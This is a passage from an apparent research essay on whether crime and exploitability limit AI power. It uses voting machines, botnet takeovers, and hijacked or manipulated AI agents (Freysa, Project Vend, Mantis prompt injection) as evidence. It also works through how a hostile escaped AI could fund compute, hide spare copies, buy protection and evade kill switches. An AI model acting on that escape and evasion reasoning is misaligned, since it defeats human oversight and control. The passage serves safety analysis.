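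In 2006, a pressure group showed that anyone who could swap the memory chips in the most common Dutch voting machine could make it miscount votes. The group also got the machine to play chess, to prove that it was an ordinary computer. The Dutch intelligence service then tested a second type of machine and found that it gave off radio signals that could reveal a vote to someone tens of metres away, according to *Netherlands*, by the National Democratic Institute (NDI). Three weeks before a national election, the responsible minister withdrew approval for this second type, which affected 1,200 machines, and Amsterdam went back to pencil and paper. Two official commissions later criticised how the government had managed the technology, according to NDI's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*. By 2008 the country had stopped using voting machines.

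Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a similar result for a different reason in *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009). It held that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge. The voting machines stored votes only electronically, so neither voters nor officials could do this. The court observed that rigging a paper election takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, while manipulated software is hard to spot and could affect a great many votes. It let the 2005 result stand because there was no sign of tampering, and it did not rule out machines that also keep a separate record of each vote.

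Criminals did not provide the warning in any of these three cases. Reviewers stopped SERVE before anyone had used it in the 2004 election, activists and an intelligence service exposed the Dutch machines, and the German case began with complaints about an election that nobody was known to have rigged. This weakens the argument that criminals will teach people to distrust AI systems. Insecurity did limit the power of these technologies, but experts and officials were responding to what an attacker could do.

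Criminals played a larger part in the decline of Adobe Flash, a program that played videos, animations and games inside web browsers. They used its many flaws to infect the computers of people who visited a website. Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone, and in 2010 Steve Jobs listed security, crashes and battery life among his reasons. Browser companies gradually restricted Flash as newer web standards took over its functions, and Adobe ended support at the end of 2020.

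Office macros are small programs inside documents that automate tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet. Criminals had been spreading malicious macros since the 1990s, but Microsoft did not announce until 2022 that Office would by default block macros in files from the internet. For years before that, a user could switch them on with a click. Microsoft paused the change for a few weeks after customers complained. Macros in a company's own files continued to work, so Microsoft removed only the riskiest use of a feature that many offices still needed.

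### What separates the two groups

The difference seems to depend mostly on whether people can notice a failure and recover from it, whether they have a substitute, and whether someone can decide for everyone.

| Technology | Can people notice and recover from a failure? | Substitute | Who could restrict it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Usually | Slower or more expensive | Nobody | Use grew |
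| Payment cards | Usually, with refunds | Cash, but not online | Card networks, which profit from use | Use grew |
| SERVE | Perhaps not | Paper ballots and fax | US Defense Department | Cancelled |
| Dutch voting machines | Perhaps not | Paper ballots | Dutch government | Withdrawn |
| Flash | Often | Newer web standards | Adobe and the browser companies | Ended |
| Macros from the internet | Often | Macros in trusted files | Microsoft | Blocked by default |

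Detection and recovery seem to matter most for voting, because nobody can undo a stolen election once the wrong government has taken office, whereas a bank can return stolen money. People put up with failures in Flash and macros for years, and a few companies restricted both once they could do so without depriving users of much.

People are much more likely to abandon an insecure technology when they have a good substitute. The German judges pointed out that officials could announce a provisional result within a few hours without any machines, so the country gave up very little by returning to paper. Email had no rival that was as cheap and as widely used. Flash would probably have lasted longer if websites had had no other way to play video.

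These conditions do not always prevent internet voting. Estonia has offered it since 2005, although the country has paper ballots and a government that could end the online option. ERR News' *Expert* reports that in the 2023 parliamentary election, about 313,000 people voted online and 301,000 on paper. In the local elections of October 2025, voters cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes online, or 46%, according to Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025). Online voters sign their encrypted ballots with a key on a smartcard, which makes impersonation harder than a simple password would.

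The ODIHR, which monitors elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, has found generally high public trust in the Estonian system and attributes it to the system's transparency. Jefferson and his colleagues would presumably reply that trust and a clean record don't rule out an undetected attack. Two governments that knew about the same basic weakness of home computers made opposite decisions. This is a reason to doubt that insecurity would keep AI out of important roles everywhere, and a single country that decides differently may be enough for a dangerous system to gain power.

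Anderson's point about the cost of switching suggests that a technology gets harder to abandon the longer it is in use. The Dutch had used voting machines widely for little more than a decade, and any town could still print ballots and find people to count them. If a company replaces its bookkeepers with AI agents and learns five years later that the agents are unsafe, it may struggle to switch back because the bookkeepers will have other jobs.

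### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Some experts put AI agents in the same category as voting machines. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, tested coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The task, which companies often advertise, was to check whether someone else's software is safe to use. The researchers hid instructions in the software, and the agent inspecting it ran the attacker's commands on its owner's computer.

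Milanov and Khlaaf believe that developers can't fix prompt injection within the model. The institute therefore advises organisations not to use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also advises against any agent that reads untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary code, reach sensitive systems or inform important decisions. It doesn't think that asking a person to approve each action solves the problem, because people under time pressure get used to clicking "yes".

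This advice would rule out much of what makes agents useful. The successful attack shows that the danger is real, but not how often attacks would succeed against a company with several layers of protection. The claim that no protection within the model can work is a judgement about future research as well as current systems.

Rescorla agrees with much of this diagnosis but reaches a different conclusion. He writes that nobody knows how to secure agents completely, and that an agent becomes untrustworthy as soon as it reads material from a third party. But he calls AI technologies "far too powerful to abandon" and expects both honest and malicious users to keep deploying new systems. A company that follows his advice to plan for misbehaviour would still give an agent some power, but less than it otherwise would.

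The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, took an intermediate position. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* quotes him as saying that people will not be able to deploy machine learning models as widely as they would like if it is trivial to make the models do bad things. This is close to the argument that insecurity limits power, but developers could still make attacks difficult enough for wide deployment without making them rare enough for safety, as happened with spam filters and card fraud.

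Some companies and advisers have sought limits. In December 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner recommended that businesses block AI browsers for now. These browsers have a built-in agent that can read web pages and act on them. By then, several insurers, including WR Berkley, had tried to exclude AI-related claims from some of their business policies.

An insurance exclusion leaves a company free to use AI but makes it bear more of any loss itself. By the rule described earlier, this should make some companies more careful. Exclusions are weaker evidence about exploitability than they seem, because they can also apply to ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. Insurers may also lack the data to set a price. If they collect enough claims to predict their losses, they could sell the cover again, and AI crime would then become an ordinary business expense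 like card fraud.

Early surveys also suggest that companies were cautious about agents. In an annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, published in November 2025, 23% of respondents said that their organisations were expanding the use of AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said that they were experimenting with them. In any single business function, however, no more than 10% reported expanding their use. This pattern would be expected if companies kept agents to peripheral work, but also in the early years of any new technology. The survey doesn't show whether any caution came from fear of crime or from doubts about whether agents work well enough.

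The popularity of OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent, suggests that people will give an AI system power even when it is known to be insecure. People run OpenClaw on their own computers and control it through messaging apps. They can connect it to their email, calendar and files, which gives it the combination of access and outside material that the AI Now Institute warns about. It became popular in early 2026, while security researchers were publishing serious flaws in it and finding malicious add-ons in its public catalogue. Some companies told their staff to keep it off work computers, but many individuals installed it anyway. In February, OpenAI hired its creator, Peter Steinberger, to work on personal agents.

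The spread of OpenClaw is evidence against the assumption that people will avoid an agent once they hear it is insecure, although a hobbyist who installs it doesn't give it control of a power station. OpenClaw's spread also weakens the idea that one party can decide for everyone whether to use an agent. A company can ban a program from its own laptops, but nobody can recall open-source software from people who have already downloaded it.

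People are also beginning to use AI agents in systems where crime is already tolerated. Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* lists cardholders' use of AI to create autonomous buying agents as a new factor in card fraud. A bank that has absorbed losses of a few cents per $100 for decades has little reason to refuse such agents outright. It is more likely to monitor the loss rate and object if it rises.

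Whether the three conditions are met therefore depends on the job. An agent that buys groceries is like a payment card, because its owner will probably notice a false order and the bank can refund the money. An agent that schedules repairs for a power company is more like a voting machine. A failure could be mistaken for bad luck, the company may still employ people who can do the work, and a regulator could forbid the agent. This is some support for the argument that exploitable systems will get less power, and it covers the jobs that matter most to that argument, since a catastrophe is more likely to involve power grids than groceries.

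The support is limited because agents can move from one kind of job to the other in small steps. As Rescorla explains, people can extend what an agent does by giving it more tools, without changing the model. A power company might begin with an agent that summarises maintenance reports, then let it suggest a schedule, and then stop checking the suggestions because they are nearly always right. There may never be a moment like Wolfowitz's memo, when one official has to decide whether to trust the system with something important.

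In the earlier model, this means there is no single value for d, the chance that people give an AI system dangerous power. Exploitability might lower d a lot for a nuclear plant and hardly at all for an online shop.

### Rivals, armies and developers

A technology is easier to restrict when nobody gains an advantage over rivals by using it. A county that counts ballots by hand doesn't lose voters to its neighbors, but a software company that refuses to use coding agents may lose customers to one that accepts the risk. Anderson's account of early markets also applies to companies that sell agents. If customers are likely to stay with the first agent that learns their habits and connects to their accounts, its developer has a reason to release it before it is secure.

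This pressure does not always favor the careless company. If it suffers a ruinous theft, the cautious company will look wise. But the cautious company has to survive until then, and if most of the loss from thefts falls on others, the careless company may never be ruined.

Military pressure to keep an insecure technology could be stronger still. The German court concluded that an election would lose very little by going back to paper, but a general who considers giving up an AI system has to think about what an enemy would gain. The AI Now Institute describes the United States as accelerating its use of AI-enabled defensive tools in intelligence and defence, and says that other governments and organisations are also racing to adopt them. It wants them to reconsider, and its own test shows why they might, since an agent that an enemy can turn against its users is a liability in war.

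Armies have a tradition of securing their communications and keeping important machines off public networks, so they may be more careful than a shop. But they also keep their failures secret, which makes it harder for others to learn from them. The Defense Department's cancellation of SERVE is a poor precedent here, because sending soldiers' ballots by post instead put nobody at a military disadvantage.

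Another gap in the argument concerns the companies that build AI. Cancelling SERVE meant that no votes passed through it. But if an AI model is kept off the market, or out of power stations, its developer can still run it on its own computers. The developer's staff may let the model write software, manage experiments or help build its successor. These are important powers for a system that might turn hostile, and they don't require any customer's trust.

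A developer has reasons to be careful, since a hijacked model could damage its research or leak its secrets. But it also has the most to gain from using its best model early. Ordinary criminals will find it harder to reach a model that the public can't use, so they would cause fewer of the small losses that are supposed to teach the developer caution.

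## Whether criminals or defenders could drain or stop a hostile AI

If an AI system gained power and turned hostile, its exploitability would limit the harm only if thieves drained its resources faster than it could replace them or someone used one of its flaws to stop it. The evidence on both is indirect and comes from ordinary malicious software that outsiders took over, non-hostile AI agents that people cheated, and experiments in which defenders tricked AI hackers.

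### What a hostile AI would need

A March 2026 report considers "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that could run hacking campaigns for weeks or months without supervision, doing the work of about ten experienced hackers with up to $1 million to spend. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete was then doubling every seven or eight months. The report extrapolates from this trend to guess that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030.

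An agent that had escaped its owner would need computing power to keep running. The report predicts that the first ones will need tens to hundreds of high-end chips. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, 100 chips would cost $6,000 a day, so a thief who took $60,000 would deprive the agent of ten days of computing. The report also suggests that early escapees might fail to cover their own costs and shut down even if nobody stole from them.

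Cryptocurrency is probably the easiest money for an AI to hold. An AI can create a cryptocurrency wallet by itself, whereas banks must check the identity of anyone who opens an account, and an AI is not a legal person. Anyone who learns the wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and no bank can reverse the payment. This hinders the police, but it also leaves the AI with no remedy after a theft. Money kept at a bank or an exchange under a false name would be safer from thieves, but the authorities could freeze the account.

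The AI could rent computing power, steal it or buy it. A company that rents out chips can cut off a suspicious customer. A stolen password works only until the account's real owner changes it, and another thief may be using the same one. Buying chips would give the AI more control, but it would need people to house and install them. According to the report, these people might steal the chips, or blackmail the AI by threatening to switch them off. This passing remark is close to a prediction that criminals would rob a hostile AI.

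Copies of the AI on different machines would also have to communicate, and each would have to decide which messages to trust. An outsider posing as a copy might give the others false orders or plant false information in any memory they share. The report includes a scenario in which an enemy state gets into an agent's command channel and turns the agent against its operator. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, would stop outsiders from posing as copies, but they would not help if a genuine copy read a hidden instruction and passed it on with a valid signature.

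### Malicious software that outsiders took over

In early 2009, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara took control of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details. They reported in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (2009) that they held it for ten days and saw more than 180,000 infections.

Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2011) describe in *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* how they took control of Torpig, a network of infected computers. Each computer used the date to calculate a web address and accepted commands from whatever server it found there. The researchers worked out the formula and noticed that Torpig's owners often didn't register the addresses in advance. The researchers then registered the addresses for three consecutive weeks themselves, and the infected computers began sending them the stolen data.

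Torpig's owners regained control through Mebroot, the program that had installed Torpig on victims' computers. Mebroot could install and update other software, and its encryption was much better than Torpig's. On 4 February, Mebroot's controllers sent out a version of Torpig with a new formula, which ended the takeover 11 days early. The researchers had decided not to order the infected machines to uninstall Torpig, because doing so might have affected them unpredictably. In November, about 50,000 infected machines were online at any one time, roughly as many as during the takeover.

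A gang could have used the same method to rob Torpig's owners. In ten days the researchers received the login details for 8,310 financial accounts and 1,660 card numbers, worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million at the black-market prices they cite. They needed only a server and a few web addresses to do it. So criminals do build systems that other people can drain cheaply. But Torpig's owners would have lost less than two weeks' income, and they might have learned only to register their addresses earlier.

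Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, also calculated addresses from the date, at first 250 a day. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that run internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, of which each machine tried 500. Registering them all at $10 each would have cost $500,000 a day, so the group persuaded registries around the world to block them.

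The new version could also pass updates from one infected machine to another. In April 2009 its creators used this method to install spam software and a fake antivirus program. They later abandoned the botnet, and the group's control of the addresses made it hard for anyone else to take it over. But the group could not clean other people's computers, and nearly a million were still infected six years later.

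The police went further with Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and used them to send the infected computers a replacement program that only the police could control. In April, that program removed Emotet. Emotet came back in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on machines it already controlled. Enough of Emotet's operators and business partners had remained to rebuild it.

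WannaCry had a more serious flaw. This ransomware worm, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. Before doing any damage, it tried to contact an unregistered web address and quit if it got an answer, probably a clumsy check for whether a security researcher was running it in a test environment. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address on the first day for about $11, without knowing what would happen, and the worm's spread slowed dramatically within hours.

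The address has held back the original version ever since, but it did not help people whose files WannaCry had already encrypted. Versions that didn't check the address appeared within days, and one variant stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2018.

A rival can also deprive hostile software of resources without taking it over. Hajime, a worm discovered in October 2016, used the same kind of default passwords to get into cameras, video recorders and routers as Mirai, a botnet used to knock websites offline. Hajime then closed the entry points that Mirai needed. It carried no attack code, and it displayed a message in which its author claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". By April 2017 the security company Kaspersky had counted nearly 300,000 devices infected with Hajime.

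Hajime existed only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it and left the device open to Mirai again. Mirai's descendants survived, but each program probably controlled fewer devices than it would have alone, which supports the idea that hostile programs crowd one another out. But Hajime's author fixed bugs in the worm after researchers published them, so their reports made it harder to exploit.

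In most of these cases outsiders gained days or months but failed to reach a second channel, a business partner or a human author who could release a new version. A hostile AI might have no human author, but it might be able to release new versions of itself. An ordinary worm cannot notice that a web address is holding it back, but an AI system that noticed could start looking for a way around it within minutes.

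### AI agents that lost money and goods

Freysa was an AI agent whose makers told it never to give away the money in its wallet, then invited the public to talk it into doing so. Players paid a fee for each message, and most of the fee went into the wallet. In November 2024, after 481 failed attempts, a player won about $47,000. In the winning message, the player pretended to start a new session with new rules and told Freysa that its function for approving payments was meant for incoming money. The player then offered to contribute $100. Freysa approved the contribution, which sent the player everything in its wallet.

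The attack worked because the model accepted a stranger's redefinition of one of its tools. A simple limit on outgoing payments in the surrounding software would have saved most of the money. Freysa was also an unusually easy target in one respect, because it had to keep accepting messages. A hostile AI could stop replying after a dozen suspicious messages about its wallet.

AIXBT, an agent that posted about cryptocurrency on the social network X, lost about $106,000 from its own wallet in March 2025. According to its maintainer, someone broke into the control panel, rather than talking the model into paying, and queued two fraudulent messages that led the agent to send the money. The maintainer moved the system to new servers and replaced its keys. At the rental price above, the stolen money would have paid for 100 chips for about two and a half weeks.

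In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The experiment shows more than the other two cases because it ran for months and the company changed the system along the way. In the first phase, employees talked Claudius into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes at a loss. When someone pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense in a shop where 99% of the customers were employees, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

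The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. A system can therefore be easy to rob and still be fairly hard to use as a weapon. The argument from exploitability depends on this combination, but this agent's developer had trained it to refuse such requests, and a hostile AI might have lost that training.

Anthropic blamed the losses partly on missing tools and partly on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. In the second phase, the shop had newer models and better software. Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, could collect payment before placing an order, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses became rare.

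In the second phase of Anthropic's shop experiment, Claudius, the AI running the shop, improved much more at honest trade than at resisting tricks. Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, so this phase doesn't show what a determined effort to prevent it would have achieved. During a vote on a name for the shop's new AI chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole section of the company had voted a certain way. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that a member of staff was now the actual chief executive, and the experiment's supervisors had to step in.

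The AI chief executive was supposed to make the shop stricter. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the number of refunds tripled under it. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A hostile AI that used one copy of itself to check another's decisions could have the same problem.

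Anthropic's employees eventually lost interest in cheating the shop, so the company invited Wall Street Journal reporters to try, and they also found ways to get free goods. In one case both agents accepted an official-looking document saying the company's board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Thieves who made a living from such tricks would presumably not lose interest as the employees did.

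Better software can evidently prevent many of the ordinary mistakes that lose money, but a tendency to believe strangers' stories is more a property of the model. It's hard to say how much of that tendency a hostile AI would keep. One that had the same kind of training might still tend to do what people ask, even though its aims had changed. But an AI that saw people as opponents would have good reason to doubt what they told it.

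None of these three losses ruined its victim, because each agent had people who could repair the system or cover the loss. Large companies have survived much larger losses. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost $1.5 billion to North Korean hackers in February 2025 and stayed open with loans from other firms. A hostile AI would have more trouble finding a lender, so a theft of the same relative size might hurt it more.

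### Hidden instructions as a defence

Prompt injection works on AI hackers too, because they have to read what the target computer sends back. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese used this to build a defence called Mantis, described in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024). Mantis sets up decoys that look easy to break into. When an intruder breaks into one, Mantis hides an instruction in the reply, where a person looking at the screen would not see it. Waiting for the break-in helps to confirm that the visitor means harm. They also found that AI agents were easier to steer once the agents seemed to be making progress.

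The hidden instruction is meant either to send the agent into an endless maze of fake folders, which keeps it busy and runs up its owner's bill, or to get the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's computer.

The researchers tested Mantis against three publicly available hacking agents running on 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted the defence as successful only if the agent both fell for the trap and failed to break into the real system. It worked more than 95% of the time. For targets, they chose three practice machines in the "very easy" category, because an agent that can break in quickly leaves the defence little time to distract it. They never saw an agent give up or turn back inside the maze, even when a single folder appeared to contain thousands of others.

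Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The models tended to reject obviously malicious commands, so the counterattack needed some disguise. A careful attacker can run the agent on an isolated computer with nothing worth taking over, and breaking into an attacker's machine raises legal problems. The maze avoids both difficulties, but it traps only the copy that enters it. The models tested are also two years old, and an attacker who knows about Mantis can prepare for it.

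Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed that a hostile web server could hijack an AI hacking tool called CAI, and then added several layers of protection to the tool. They compare this kind of attack, called prompt injection, to cross-site scripting, an old way of slipping malicious code into web pages that took the security profession a great deal of work to address. If they are right, people who build AI hackers can reduce this weakness, but not quickly or with a single fix.

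The March 2026 report is more doubtful about using such tricks against a highly capable agent. It calls this a speculative long shot and advises against making it a main line of defence. The most reliable attacks require a copy of the model's weights. Without one, testers usually need hundreds or thousands of tries and have to see how the model responds, much as Freysa's players did. A defender who meets an unknown AI may have only brief contact with it. The defender also has to leave the hidden text somewhere the AI will read it, and whoever released the AI will probably have added filters.

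Defenders would have better odds if the AI had to use a database or service they controlled. They would also have better odds if it ran on an open-weight model, because they could download the same model and attack their copy as often as they liked.

The report lists other countermeasures, including stricter identity checks at companies that rent out computing power, decoys that detect AI intruders, and cutting off a data centre's electricity. It describes these as starting points rather than validated solutions, and notes that research on stopping autonomous agents is young and many of the measures remain theoretical or untested. But it argues that steady pressure from the authorities might keep runaway agents at a tolerable level, much as it does with human cybercriminals.

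The people who build such agents will try to make them hard to exploit. A military that releases one wants to be able to stop it but doesn't want its enemies to be able to. The report suggests a trigger that only the owner knows and a built-in monitor that erases the agent when it detects tampering. Neither is mature. The owner would have to get the trigger to an agent that may be out of contact, and would have to keep the agent from discovering and disabling it. An enemy who could fake the signs of tampering might be able to set off the monitor.

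Kill switches can work in practice. In 2023 someone used one to shut down Mozi, a large botnet of household devices. To remain outside human control, a hostile AI would need to lack such a switch, remove it, or have a developer who refused to use it. It would also have to keep its aims while adapting to new circumstances. The report describes this as a real obstacle because an AI's objectives, unlike a worm's fixed instructions, may drift over time.

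### Spare copies and thieves with other plans

A hostile AI could protect itself against both thieves and defenders by keeping spare copies. The weights of today's largest open models take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, which is a lot to move unnoticed in an emergency, so the AI would do better to hide copies in advance. An AI built on an open-weight model would only have to save its own software and notes, because it could download the weights again.

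Copies give less protection if they all have the same flaw. Suppose an AI divides its money among ten copies, and a thief has a 10% chance each month of emptying any given copy's wallet. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing everything in a given month is one in ten billion. If the same trick works on all ten, and the thief can repeat it before the copies warn one another, the chance is 10%. The March 2026 report adds that each extra copy of the weights gives defenders another one they might seize and study for weaknesses.

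This gives attackers of a hostile AI an advantage, but it may not last. Nobody can trick a dormant copy of the AI, because it reads nothing, and a surviving copy could warn it about the flaw when it starts up. The AI would have lost some income but learned from the attack, as Torpig's owners did.

Thieves may also prefer to keep the AI running. Torpig's steady supply of stolen bank details would have been worth more to a gang than shutting the botnet down, and a thief with access to a hostile AI's wallet could take a little each month instead of everything at once. He would then have reason to hide the AI from the police and to close the flaw he had used so that no rival could exploit it, as the Hajime worm did on the devices it entered. This would make the AI harder for anyone else to stop.

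Other criminals might do better by trading with the AI than by robbing it. A money launderer, for example, might handle regular payments for it and keep a share f of each as his fee. If the arrangement has a chance e of ending after each payment, perhaps because the police arrest him, he can expect to handle 1/e payments in all and earn f/e times the size of one payment. If he steals the first payment, he gets all of it but nothing afterwards. He therefore earns more by staying honest when f is greater than e.

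With a fee of 10% and a 5% chance of the arrangement ending with each payment, the launderer would earn twice as much by staying honest as by stealing. If the chance rose to 20%, he would earn twice as much by stealing. The calculation leaves out punishment for theft, which would favour honesty. It also assumes that all payments are the same size, though an unusually large one would be more tempting to steal.

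Criminals sometimes cheat partners who cannot go to the police. In March 2024 the ransomware gang ALPHV received $22 million from the American payments company Change Healthcare and then disappeared. The partner who said he had carried out the attack complained that he never got his share. The stolen data remained dangerous after he lost the money. He said he still had it, and another gang soon used it to demand a second ransom.

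A hostile AI could also pay for protection. The March 2026 report compares this to scam centres in Myanmar, which pay local militias to leave them alone, and suggests that a runaway agent might find shelter in a country with a weak or corrupt government. The report calls the idea highly speculative, partly because the AI would need great skill at negotiation and most people would be extremely wary of it. The AI could try to get around this wariness by posing as a human gang, or by hiring people who did not know what they were working for.

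The launderer's choice suggests that partners are most likely to rob the AI when they expect the arrangement to end soon, for example because the police are closing in. They have more reason to stay honest while the AI is still quietly gathering resources and paying on time, although draining it then would do the most good.

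## Whether small crimes prompt repairs before a catastrophe

Even if nobody can rob or stop a hostile AI, ordinary crime might help earlier by showing people which weaknesses to repair. For that to happen, a loss must occur early enough, the victim must notice it, someone must trace it to a flaw, someone who can fix the flaw must have a reason to, and the fix must also work where a catastrophe could occur. Any of these steps can fail. A thief who copies data leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. An investigator may learn that money left an account but not whether an AI agent obeyed a hidden instruction or someone guessed a password. The manufacturer may lose nothing from the crime and so have little reason to fix the flaw. Even if it does, a fix that protects a payroll system may not protect a dam.

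If each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, a theft would lead to a useful repair about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Frequent crime improves the odds of a repair when a step fails by chance, because the next theft provides another opportunity, but it doesn't help if the cause is permanent.

### Worms that led to repairs

The best historical evidence for the argument comes from worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the internet, which connected about 60,000 computers at the time. The worm exploited flaws in common programs and guessed passwords. Morris had programmed it to copy itself one time in seven onto machines that already seemed to have a copy, and many computers slowed to a halt under the load. A common but rough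 estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines.

University programmers analysed the worm and wrote fixes within a day or so, but many sites had disconnected from the network and couldn't receive them. Within weeks, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to collect reports of attacks and coordinate the response. Many countries later set up similar teams.

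The worm's excessive copying helped people notice it, and a quieter worm might have spread for much longer. One of the flaws it exploited was a buffer overflow, in which a program copies incoming text into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. An overlong message can then overwrite nearby memory and make the computer run the attacker's commands. Administrators fixed the program that had this flaw, but programmers kept making the same mistake in others. In July 2001, the Code Red worm used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server to infect about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours.

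Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. In September another worm, Nimda, spread through email, websites and shared folders. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to immediately look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", which put security ahead of new features. The company then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while its programmers took security training and looked for flaws.

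The results took longer, as two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, spread through Microsoft software in 2003, and Microsoft did not turn on the Windows firewall by default until August 2004. Still, this is an example of attacks causing a powerful company to change how it worked. It helped that Microsoft could change the product for all its users and stood to lose customers if it didn't.

These worms are weaker evidence about criminals in particular. Morris was not trying to make money, and neither Code Red nor Nimda had an obvious way of making any. People noticed the worms because they disrupted so many computers. Thieves usually have reason to avoid attention, so people may learn less from profit-seeking crime than they did from these worms.

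### Mirai and the cost of waiting

A flaw can go unfixed when the people who could fix it don't suffer from it, as cheap household devices show. In 2016 three young Americans built Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers that competed with the Hajime worm. It got into devices by trying about 60 combinations of factory-set usernames and passwords, and at its peak it controlled roughly 600,000 of them. Its creators used it to make money, partly by renting it out for attacks on other people's websites.

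One of the creators of the Mirai malware published its code. On 21 October 2016, attackers used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other popular sites for hours.

People noticed the attack immediately and soon understood the flaw. Manufacturers could fix it cheaply by giving each device its own password. But the incentive problem that Anderson described still applied. An infected camera usually kept working, so its owner had little reason to complain and its manufacturer had little reason to change the design.

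Governments eventually began to regulate the security of connected devices. A California law requiring reasonable security in these devices took effect in January 2020, and Britain's ban on shared default passwords followed in April 2024. The main requirements of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will apply from December 2027, eleven years after the attack on Dyn, and many old devices will still be in use then.

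Mirai was a relatively easy case to learn from because the damage was conspicuous and the remedy was simple. If it still takes three to eleven years to require that remedy by law, regulation prompted by crime may come too late for AI. Few companies were using AI agents three years before the attacks of autumn 2026.

### The holes that thieves leave alone

The repair argument also depends on criminals exploiting the flaws that matter. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley explain why they often don't. They wanted to know why an estimated less than 5% of users have an account hijacked each year, when 90% of people in a survey they cite reused a password across accounts.

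Their answer is that a thief who attacks people in bulk needs the attack to pay on average. In simplified form, his expected profit from attacking N people is:

profit = (1 − b) × N × p × G − C

Here b is the chance that a bank or another service blocks the fraud, p is the chance that a person falls for the attack, G is the gain from each person who does, and C is the total cost.

One of their examples is a thief who guesses passwords from the names of people's dogs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding out a stranger's dog's name costs $5 of someone's time, that the name opens one bank account in ten, that an open account is worth $300, and that the bank blocks 90% of thefts. The thief can expect 0.1 × 0.1 × $300 = $3 from each person, so he loses $2 per person on average and gives up, even though many accounts are easy to open.

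People who use their dog's name as a password therefore mostly escape harm and have no reason to stop. Other people's better passwords protect them, because a thief can't tell in advance who has been careless. Large numbers of computers can go unpatched for the same reason. Florêncio and Herley mention a flaw in the internet's address system that had almost no visible consequences, even though close to half of the relevant servers were still unpatched when a researcher disclosed it.

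Choosing targets is difficult too. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) supposes that one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and that a thief must succeed in one of every 20 attempts to cover his costs. The thief then needs a sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones, because 1/20 divided by 1/10,000 is 500. In the mammogram figures Herley cites, a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among healthy women (94% versus 6.5%), so a thief with equally good information about his victims would still lose money.

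Thieves also use only some of the flaws available to them. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that mass attackers stick with a few easy flaws and take up new ones slowly because turning a flaw into a working attack takes a lot of initial work. Data from two million attack signatures supported their predictions.

Herley advises defenders to prioritize stopping attacks that clearly succeed. This is sensible for anyone with a limited budget whose main worry is theft. But it leaves open the security holes that thieves ignore, and both of Herley's papers set aside attackers who want something other than money. A saboteur or a hostile AI could use a hole that no thief found worthwhile.

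Such holes can also become profitable suddenly. If an AI agent could find the dog's name for five cents instead of $5, the thief would make $2.95 per person instead of losing $2. If all his costs fell by a factor of 100, he would need only one success in 2,000 attempts. His sign would then need to be only five times as common among good targets as among bad ones, and a sign as informative as a mammogram would be more than enough.

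This kind of crime might be almost nonexistent until it becomes cheaper to commit, and then become common soon afterwards, so there would be little to learn from beforehand. It could also increase suddenly if the stakes rose, for example because a company gave an AI agent control of its payments, or if attackers learned to combine weaknesses that were useless separately. A misaligned AI that would otherwise be too weak to cause a catastrophe might be able to cause one by using weaknesses that people hadn't fixed because nobody was exploiting them.

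Even if attacks become cheaper, thieves must still turn access into money, which Herley stresses is a lot harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can do this only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce.

### The attacks of autumn 2026
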